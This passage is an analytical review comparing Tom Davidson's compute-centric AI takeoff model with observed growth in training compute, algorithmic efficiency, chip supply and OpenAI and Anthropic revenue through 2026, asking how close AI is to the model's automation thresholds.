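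Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon account for most of a run's compute, and any further increase would make the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public figure for its training compute, so nobody can confirm the prediction.

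The model has no place for a smaller run that produces a better AI, except as an improvement in software.

### Where the extra compute came from

In the model, the largest runs grow mainly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to them, with that share multiplying by 1.55 to 1.73 each year. The share appears to have barely changed between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The computing power sold per quarter rose about 24-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2025, calculated by multiplying each chip's sales by its performance in Epoch AI's quarterly table. The largest run grew about 25-fold over nearly the same period. Larger runs came from a much larger supply of chips, which the model assumed would grow slowly.

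The answer for chip spending depends on what counts as the world's chips. If Davidson meant a broader pool of computing hardware, some of the growth in AI chip spending would count as a rising share of that pool. Spending on the largest run would be the same under either definition.

The distinction matters for the automation span because the model caps the largest run's share of computing at about 10%, while its limit on total spending is much further away. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that installed AI computing capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. With the same utilisation as above, those chips could perform between 7e28 and 1.6e29 FLOP in a year, so a run the size of Grok 4 takes 0.3% to 0.7% of the total. The share could therefore grow by a factor of about 14 to 33 before reaching the cap. Davidson expected a factor of 10 to 100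 to be left by 2030, which is about what is left already.

### Why the cost of a final run is a poor measure of investment

Most of what a developer spends on compute is not for final training runs, the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs. The rest went to experiments at different scales, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users.

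The $5 billion is based on investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, with the last quarter projected. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Mid-range values give about $400 million, and the full range is $130 million to $1.2 billion.

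Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess at the cost of one video model, and would be about 12% without that model. These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

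The size of a company's final training runs can be a misleading guide to its spending. In 2025, OpenAI released a flagship model with a smaller final training run than its predecessor's, while its research compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew much faster than that budget.

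| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

The 17-fold increase over two years works out to about the same annual rate as the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. So developers' capacity to do research has grown steadily even when their largest training runs, which the model uses to measure AI progress, haven't.

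### How the inputs compare with the model

The table shows growth as yearly multiples. The model's figures are for the years before wake-up.

| Quantity | Model | Observed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 1.25 | 3.1 in 2024, 1.6 in 2025 | Well ahead |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.25 | 1.8 planned for 2026 | Well ahead, but covers more than chips |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.07 to 1.28 | 1.4 to 1.5 since 2023 | Ahead, after a slow start |
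| Cost of the largest run | 1.9 to 2.2 | 2.4 since 2016; 3.5 on the latest estimate | Ahead |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 2.0 to 2.8 | 4 to 5 | Ahead |
| Physical compute in most leading models, to September 2025 | 2.0 to 2.8 | Under 1.6 | Behind |
| Share of new AI chips in the largest run | 1.55 to 1.73 | About 1 | Behind |

Spending has grown even faster than the model assumes it will after wake-up. The largest training runs are also ahead of the model, because the industry bought far more chips instead of concentrating them in one run, which Davidson didn't expect.

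### How much room is left

Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute can grow only if developers use more chips at once or faster ones.

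Using more chips at once requires larger sites and more power. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and the largest sites in 2026 are approaching a gigawatt. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Meta used the whole site for one nine-month run, it could perform about 1.3e28 to 3e28 FLOP, or 26 to 61 times Grok 4's total. Growth of four to five times a year since Grok 4 would require a run 90 to 190 times as large as Grok 4's by the time that run finished. To stay on trend, developers would have to spread a single run over several sites or build a site larger than Hyperion by then.

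The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's 15 million or more. Their capacity can grow faster than the world total only while their share of it rises. If their capacity keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would use all of it after about two years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, as Epoch AI argued in May 2026. Supply was still rising quickly later that year. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

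If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales do now, their physical compute would still rise by about 0.4 OOMs a year. That is twice what the model expects from chip spending and better hardware once the largest run's share of chips has reached its ceiling. Sustaining that growth would also take far more money. In an August 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI thought that continuing to scale until 2030 would depend on whether developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. By May 2026, AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output. Three more years of growth at 77%, the rate the four largest spenders planned for 2026, would take it to about $5.5 trillion a year, or 4% to 5% of 2026 world output.

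## How fast has effective compute grown, and how far off was the model?

Physical compute explains only part of the model's shortfall. The rest comes from software, where the forecast was less accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, while the model's assumptions imply 2.5- to 3.6-fold. No other measurable input was so far off. The model almost certainly underestimated this growth, but the size of the error is much less certain because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from almost nothing to a sixtyfold gain each year.

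### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure progress in algorithms indirectly, by tracking how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If matching a given test score took 100 units of compute in one year and 25 units two years later, software efficiency improved fourfold, or doubled each year.

To get their 16-month halving time for image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading open-source systems from 2012 to 2019, trained each one only until it matched the score of the 2012 system AlexNet, and counted the operations this took.

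The measured speed of progress depends on which score researchers hold fixed. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that apparent progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks, where much room for improvement remains, than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so the 16-month figure probably understated progress on the most capable systems.

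"Algorithmic progress" also has two meanings. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier system's capabilities. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that leading developers get from better methods with a given amount of compute. The Full Takeoff Model needs a figure for frontier progress, because the model tracks the largest training run.

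Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress since 2012 requires knowing how well a system would have performed if someone had spent vastly more compute on 2012 methods. Nobody did, so researchers train models of different sizes with the old methods and extrapolate.

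Progress in catching up and progress at the frontier can happen at very different rates. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on its output, and rivals know the goal is within reach. Both effects make it faster to catch up but don't advance the frontier. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods may be worth more there than anywhere else.

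### Why Davidson chose two and a half years

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains how Davidson calculated the 2.5-year doubling time that he preferred to the faster measurements. He first estimated how efficiency had risen with research effort. A 16-month halving time means that efficiency grows continuously at 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu had estimated the growth of research effort in three fields from the number of people publishing papers, adjusted for pay in their countries. After Davidson adjusted those estimates for inflation, they showed effort growing at 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Dividing 52 by 20, he found that each doubling of cumulative research in computer vision went with about 2.5 doublings of efficiency.

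He then halved this figure to 1.25 because he accepted Cotra's argument that gains on a narrow benchmark overstate progress towards more general AI. He added that people may tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. With research effort growing at 20% a year, the halved figure gives software growth of 25% a year, or a doubling every two and a half to three years.

He also knew of evidence against the adjustment. Some new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and people he had spoken to thought language models were improving faster than image classifiers. He kept the adjustment partly to stay consistent with Cotra. His simulations drew the figure from a range of 0.8 to 5, so they included much faster software progress than his best guess.

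With hindsight, Davidson's report contained the numbers for a better forecast. Language models turned out to be the systems that mattered, and multiplying the 36% growth in language research by the original returns estimate of 2.5 gives 90% a year. Compounded continuously, that makes software about 2.5 times as efficient each year. But the calculation combines research growth from one field with returns from another, and Davidson suspected that counting authors overstated the growth, so in 2023 it was only a plausible alternative.

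At least one forecast from that year, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, did start from such a rate. It projected when AI could automate science, and *Now THIS is forecasting* by Convergence Analysis explains that it began with 0.4 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year (again 2.5 times a year), a figure from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on computer vision. Users could then adjust the rate for AI that might transform society, an adjustment Cotra and Davidson had already made by choosing a slower rate. The Direct Approach's median date for transformative AI was 2033, ten years before Davidson's median for full automation. Software assumptions explain only part of that difference, because the Direct Approach also defined its target and estimated the compute needed for it differently.

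### What later studies found

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites three estimates of how quickly better methods halve the compute needed. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is the slowest. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate centres on nine months, with wide uncertainty, and a 2024 study of language models found about eight. *GATE* concludes that compute needs halve roughly once a year, a more cautious estimate than the two newer ones.

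A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues is the standard reference for the claim that software improves about threefold a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated a faster rate using a different method. A single benchmark can track progress only briefly, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The researchers therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical framework, which assigns each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve. It stays at the level of random guessing while the model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, climbs as the two come close, and flattens near 100%.

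They then compared frontier models' capability with their training compute to separate the gains from more compute and the gains from better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction per year. One likely reason is that later models usually also have larger training runs, so few models in the data can help separate the effects of software and compute.

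This method covers models released up to November 2025 and counts gains from post-training, which a study of pre-training misses. But it also counts some things that aren't real software progress, such as any increase in scores that comes from developers tuning their models to do well on the benchmarks.

MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress are much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median of these lines gives the 16-fold rate, and an average with subjective weights gives 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60.

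The lines range from a twofold improvement a year at one score to about 30,000-fold a year at another, though the 30,000-fold line covers only seven months of 2025. The rates don't rise steadily with the score, so these data don't clearly support the idea that progress is faster on harder tasks.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the results came mostly from two models that used a lot of compute for their performance, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44 times, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Many proprietary models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute, and the index's scores for some older models are estimates of unclear origin. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained with benchmarks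 in mind. The author expected 20 times for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold in a year, so they disagreed more about the method than the result.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption | AI able to do all cognitive work | about 1.3 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
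| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | about 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho, 2025 | Frontier models, to November 2025 | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

MIRI's rate measures how quickly other developers can cheaply match a level the leaders have reached. Using it in the takeoff model would be a mistake, because there it would mean that the largest training runs gain that much each year.

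All these studies count any improvement that doesn't come from more training compute, including better data, as software. Davidson's framework has no separate input for data either. The estimates also don't measure how much compute developers spend on experiments to find better methods. At OpenAI, experiments and other research take up most of the research compute, and that budget has been growing fast. If software improves mainly because developers run more experiments, a chip shortage would slow effective compute by slowing both software progress and the growth of physical compute.

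### Four years of growth at the observed rate

Astral Codex Ten gets its figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute by multiplying 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by a threefold gain in software. John Crox, whose 2025 review of Davidson's model supplied much of the comparison, gives about 12 because he uses a higher figure for physical compute. The article attributes a forecast of 3.6-fold annual growth to both Cotra and Davidson, but that is too high for Cotra. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, she forecast that effective compute would initially grow by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.3 times.

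Growth of 10.7 times a year is 1.03 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Over four years it comes to 4.1 OOMs, or a multiple of about 13,000. The model's low estimate of 2.5 times a year gives 1.6 OOMs over the same period.

| Path | Growth per year | OOMs in four years | Years needed for 4.1 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, low estimate | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Model, high estimate | 3.6 times | 2.2 | 7.4 |
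| Model after wake-up | 5 times | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Observed trend | 10.7 times | 4.1 | 4 |

At the model's growth rate, effective compute would therefore have taken about ten years to grow as much as the observed trend does in four, and almost six years even at the model's faster rate after wake-up. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for three fifths to three quarters of the shortfall. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year is 81 times as efficient after four years, while Davidson's rates make it 2.4 to 3 times as efficient.

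Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. Threefold software gains each year since 2022 bring that to about 1.4e28 FLOP of effective compute, by 2022 standards. On the takeoff model's path, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used between 5e25 and 1.4e26 effective FLOP, so Grok 4 was roughly 100 to 300 times ahead. Part of that lead comes from the model's low starting point.

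Davidson measures effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI relative to 2022 algorithms, a difference that matters more than it seemed to in 2023. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the two base years give figures that differ by a factor of nine, almost an order of magnitude. Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.2e29 FLOP by 2020 standards. An estimate of how far AI has to go therefore needs to use the same base year for the training run and the compute requirement.

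### How well the tenfold figure holds up

The threefold software rate is a historical trend that ends in 2023, so using it for 2023 to 2026 assumes that progress continued at the same pace. If software efficiency only doubled each year, as GATE concluded, effective compute would have grown by 3.4 OOMs in four years. At Ho's sixfold rate, it would have grown by 5.3. The total would fall to the model's high estimate of 2.2 OOMs only if software had not improved at all while physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Ho's range does extend that low, but models improved greatly in the two and a half years after GPT-4, when most of the leading ones used less than three times its compute. It's hard to see how they could have improved that much without better software.

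Physical compute may also have grown more slowly than 3.6 times a year. If no training run by late 2026 has used more compute than Grok 4's, the largest run has grown 25-fold in the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, or 2.5 times a year. That is within the takeoff model's range for physical compute. With threefold software gains a year, effective compute would still grow by 3.5 OOMs over four years, and software would account for nearly all of the growth beyond the takeoff model's prediction.

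A harsher test uses the best models instead of the largest. Their physical compute grew less than 1.6-fold a year up to September 2025. Multiplying 1.6 by three gives growth of at most 4.8-fold a year, or 2.7 OOMs in four years, which is still slightly above the model's path.

The threefold rate is probably too low for this test, though. When a developer gets a better model from a smaller run, physical compute falls and software efficiency rises, and a trend measured on pre-training up to 2023 misses that rise. Ho's sixfold rate covers these later methods. Multiplying it by 1.6 gives 9.6 times a year, close to the 10.7 from the largest runs. The match is partly luck, given how wide Ho's range is. But estimates of the total should vary less than estimates of its parts, because shifting effort from larger runs to better methods lowers one factor and raises the other.

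Growth stays above the model's low estimate in all of these tests, and it falls to the high estimate only if we assume no software progress. A range of about five to ten times a year fits the evidence better than a precise figure of 10.7, though growth could have been faster than that range.

### Longer thinking as a substitute for training

Effective compute in the largest training run doesn't include the compute used for inference. This omission became serious in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

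Davidson had anticipated that more inference could make up for less training. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson therefore suggested that a training run ten times too small for full automation might still be enough if the AI had 100 times as long to think. He expected developers to have enough spare chips for this.

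In his example, a developer trains an AI with 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement, and then runs it on enough chips for 100 billion fully capable systems. It might do the work of only one billion such systems, but the smaller training run can still be worthwhile when only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems.

The model's limit on this trade ranked seventh among the inputs that most affect the length of the span. The trade affects which tasks AI can automate but doesn't add to effective compute in the largest training run, so comparing effective compute alone can miss much of the improvement in what AI can do.

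In the takeoff model, AI can trade training for thinking time from the start, but developers first had to find training methods that made long chains of reasoning productive across many kinds of problem. Since the first reasoning models, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 6 points may understate what non-reasoning models could have achieved, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning. Still, the difference suggests that a large part of recent progress depends on the new training methods.

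This may explain some of the difference between the threefold and sixfold software rates. The threefold rate comes from data that end before reasoning models existed. Ho's sixfold rate comes from benchmark scores that include those models, so it includes the gains from longer thinking as software improvements.

Counting gains from longer thinking as software progress causes a problem in the takeoff model, which assumes that better software also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. Longer thinking improves each answer but uses more compute per answer, so the same hardware supports fewer copies. A sixfold rate would therefore make the model overestimate how much work AI could do, even if that rate were correct for answer quality.

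By Davidson's estimate, thinking for 100 times as long is worth about one OOM of training compute. Adding that to the observed trend gives 5.1 OOMs over four years instead of 4.1. Astral Codex Ten says reasoning models were probably too small a change to be a major cause of the forecast's error. One OOM is small compared with the twelve or so that Cotra's model had to cover, but it equals about a year of growth at the observed rate. Gaining another OOM this way would require another hundredfold increase in thinking time, and Davidson thought the total gain would be 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more.

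Because of these limits, the thinking time developers are adding before AI reaches the 20% mark will help it get there sooner but leave less to add during the automation span. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in just under four years with no help from AI in research, compared with eight years in his toy model.

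## How close is AI's economic value to the model's 1%, 6% and 20% marks?

Faster growth in effective compute brings the automation span closer only if it lets AI take over more paid work. Nobody can directly measure how much work AI could take over, but what customers pay for AI gives some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $118 billion a year. By Davidson's conversion from dollars to tasks, that equals about 0.24% of the world's cognitive work, which is about a quarter of the 1% mark and a twenty-fifth of the 6% mark, where investment accelerates in the model.

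### Converting dollars into tasks

Davidson took world output to be about $100 trillion a year, with half going to labour, so 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth $0.5 trillion a year. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He didn't know how reliable those estimates were. He also thought his dollar values were a bit high, because many tasks include some physical labour.

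World output has since grown to $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic uses a narrower base in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. It values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. That base leaves out the thinking that manual workers do, which Davidson counts, so it makes each mark look easier to reach.

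| Share of cognitive tasks | Davidson's base | World output of $118 trillion | Anthropic's base | Multiple of the two companies' revenue, on Davidson's base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | $0.59 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 4 |
| 6% | $3 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 25 |
| 20% | $10 trillion | $11.8 trillion | $8 trillion | 85 |

Changing the base moves the two companies' current share only between 0.2% and 0.3%.

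### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company published them in a legal filing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier. An amended filing in November reported third-quarter revenue of $16.9 billion, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

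OpenAI is private, and its recent figures come from unnamed people. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that one of them told Bloomberg third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. OpenAI declined to comment. Reports give different figures for its run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year).

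| Measure | Annual pace | Where the figure comes from | Share of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter times four | $68 billion | Company filing | 0.14% |
| OpenAI, third quarter times four | $40 billion | Unnamed person | 0.08% |
| OpenAI, late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources | 0.14% |
| OpenAI, end of November | $50 billion | Press report | 0.10% |

The $70 billion figure comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The $50 billion figure comes from NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which relies on a report in The Guardian and adds that the rate was roughly the same in September. The quarterly figure supports $50 billion. If OpenAI's revenue grew steadily at 50% a quarter, its annual rate at the end of September was about 22% above the quarter's average, or $49 billion. The rate could have reached $70 billion only if sales jumped in the last weeks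 of the quarter or OpenAI defines recurring revenue more broadly.

By the same calculation, Anthropic's pace at the end of September was about $81 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion, or 0.26% of cognitive tasks. Using the disputed $70 billion for OpenAI instead would raise the total to 0.3%. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so any sum is approximate.

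OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year from now on, it would pass $0.5 trillion in early 2028, $3 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion around the end of 2030. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson wrote that AI might be adding more than $3 trillion a year to world output by 2030. His model doesn't reach $3 trillion, its 6% mark, until about 2034.

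Steady tripling looks optimistic after recent months. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%, and OpenAI ended November almost 20% below its internal target for the final quarter. Much of this may be due to particular products. NDTV Profit linked OpenAI's shortfall largely to a weak reception for its GPT-6.2 model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed Anthropic's slowdown on unpopular models and a strong competitor, and expected growth to pick up again.

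### Why revenue is a poor measure of work done

Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it, whereas revenue depends on what customers pay for AI. If AI does $50 worth of human work for $5, the developer's revenue is only $5. The two companies' current revenue would represent 6% of cognitive tasks if AI did $25 worth of human work for every dollar customers spend, and 20% if it did $85 worth.

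Price cuts make the problem worse. OpenAI recently introduced a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing and data entry at half the price of two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A customer who moves invoice processing to it from one of those two automates just as much work, but OpenAI's revenue from that work halves.

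Much of the use of AI brings in almost no revenue. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. That implies more than a billion people use it without paying, although OpenAI now earns some money from them through advertising. The two companies' revenue also leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers earn from AI.

Some errors go the other way. Customers pay for trials that never replace any work, and for new activities that nobody was paid to do in 2020 and that Davidson's weights therefore exclude. OpenAI's prices may also be too low to last, since it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter (an adjusted operating margin of -109%). If it raised prices, some uses would stop being profitable for customers and would no longer count as work that AI can readily do. But research accounts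 for a large part of OpenAI's spending, so the loss doesn't show that it charges less than the cost of serving its users.

These errors probably don't cancel, because AI can cost far less than labour. If each dollar of revenue stood for four dollars of paid work, AI would already be doing about 1% of cognitive tasks. A figure of $25 of work per dollar is much harder to believe for AI as people use it today, since customers would then be getting $3 trillion of work, about 2.5% of world output, from two companies.

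### Adoption and output

Many large firms pay for AI but spend little on it compared with their wage bills. More than 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, including the ten largest US companies and more than half of the Fortune 500. They accounted for $12 billion of its revenue in the first half of 2026, an average of about $1 million each. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 employees on $80,000 each would spend about $2 million a year on AI, or 0.25% of its $800 million wage bill. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's customers vary in size and may also buy from its rivals.

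Counting the firms that use AI doesn't solve the problem, because a company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a whole department.

The benefits also seem to be uneven. Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, found the customer examples in Anthropic's filing impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but poor in other industries. A company tends to pick its best examples for a prospectus, so weak ones suggest that most other industries have gained little so far. They are weaker evidence of what AI could do there if firms spent a year reorganising around it.

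Effects of this size are too small to show up in statistics on world economic growth. The two companies' revenue equals 0.1% of world output, or about twelve days of growth at the roughly 3% a year that Davidson assumes without AI. If the true value were five times the revenue and had built up over three years, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Even the 6% mark, $3 trillion of extra output, is only about one year of growth at the rate Davidson assumes.

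GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from free chatbots. It counts the construction of a data centre as output before anyone has used it, so AI investment can make a country grow faster while AI itself does little work.

Forecasts of AI's economic effect are much larger than anything visible so far. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the impact will total $22.5 trillion through 2031, and considers it too low. Over six years, that averages nearly $4 trillion a year, which is above the 6% mark. But this is a forecast, and Anthropic cites it while selling shares, so it is weak evidence of AI's value in 2026.

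### Why firms may use less than AI can do

Davidson's marks refer to what AI could readily automate, and firms may take far longer to adopt it than the one year he allowed. He expected three main causes of delay. New technologies such as computers and the internet have typically taken decades to affect GDP growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that AI threatens to replace would try to block it. People would also be cautious about handing decisions to AI, even with good evidence that it is safe.

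Another obstacle is that firms usually organise a job around one person who knows its full context, and redesigning the process so that software can do part of it takes years. Developers may also prefer to use their best systems to improve AI before selling them widely. Davidson expected much shorter delays in AI research, where regulation is lighter and the developers are their own customers.

He took seriously the possibility that AI's abilities would be far ahead of its use. In the companion post, he estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first became able to disempower humanity, and warned that this number was especially shaky. We therefore can't conclude from low revenue that AI's abilities are still below the 6% mark.

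### Has wake-up already happened?

Davidson suggested that investment might accelerate because AI companies reinvest what they earn or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. He modelled neither in detail and used the 6% mark as the trigger instead.

Both kinds of money arrived while AI's realised value was far below that. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so sales covered nearly all of its costs, including almost $9 billion for compute and infrastructure. It had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding and held $112.4 billion in cash in June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. OpenAI relies much more on outside money, since its operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

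Spending on AI chips has already grown faster than the model assumes it will even after wake-up. The capital spending that the four largest technology companies planned for 2026 is about six times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the model's wake-up also includes a rapid rise in the largest training run's share of the world's chips, and that had not begun by mid-2025.

If the trigger is simply too high, lowering it would fix the model. Davidson was not firmly attached to 6%, and in the companion post he gave "more than 3%" as an example of when investment would grow. But 3% is worth $1.5 trillion, about 13 times the two companies' revenue, so a trigger based on realised value would have to be well under 1%. If investors do respond to what AI earns, spending should rise and fall with sales. There are some signs of this. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is now raising less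 money than it had planned, at a lower valuation, and concern about its revenue contributed to a 5.2% fall in South Korea's main share index. If investors respond in this way, investment would keep growing as AI approached 20%, and some of the acceleration would still come during the span.

Investors may instead be paying for what they expect AI to do later. Anthropic's spending commitments support this explanation, because current sales alone would not justify them. The company has agreed to spend $895 billion by 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year over the next four years, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with Anthropic arguing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

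Early investment brings the 20% mark forward, but it also uses up investment growth that the model expected during the span. Davidson's strongest argument for a very fast span relied partly on AI investment being low enough to rise 10- to 100-fold very quickly. AI investment was in the tens of billions of dollars in 2023, but another tenfold rise in AI capital spending from its May 2026 level would take more than 8% of world output.

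Growth in the largest run's share of chips could run out in the same way. If the share had already reached its ceiling when AI passed 20%, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs in Davidson's toy model would take ten years instead of eight, and a gap of 2 OOMs would take five years instead of two or three. If developers began raising the share now at the model's rate, they would reach the ceiling in four to five years, around 2030 or 2031. If AI reached 20% after that, a rising share could no longer shorten the crossing.

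Today's spending would look the same if investors were wrong. OpenAI's run rate barely moved between September and November, and the model cannot represent a fall in investment. A slump before AI reached 20% would delay that mark and leave more room to increase spending later. If investment then recovered once AI was clearly useful, the surge would come during the span, as Davidson assumed, and his estimate of about three years would be easier to defend. A slump after AI passed 20% would lengthen the span.

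Another possibility is that the trigger is about right and AI can already do far more than firms use it for. The model requires about 5e30 FLOP of effective compute to reach 6% of tasks. Grok 4 used about 1.2e29 by 2020 standards, roughly 40 times less. Davidson thought longer thinking might make up for a gap of that size (1.6 OOMs), so the 6% mark could already be within reach even on his schedule. At his exchange rate between thinking and training compute, however, closing the gap would take well over a thousand times as much thinking, which would be too expensive for many tasks.

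If AI can already do 6% of tasks, the effect on the span depends on how much compute the remaining tasks require. If the hardest ones still require 1e36 FLOP, the easy tasks are easier than Davidson thought, so the gap between easy and hard tasks is wider and the span is longer. If all the requirements are lower than he assumed, full automation is closer too, and the span could be shorter.

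## How much software work and AI research can AI now do?

AI revenue comes from every kind of work, but the model predicts that AI research will pass 20% automation years before the whole economy does. If any part of the automation span has begun, it has begun in AI research. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and an outside evaluator has examined Anthropic's internal data.

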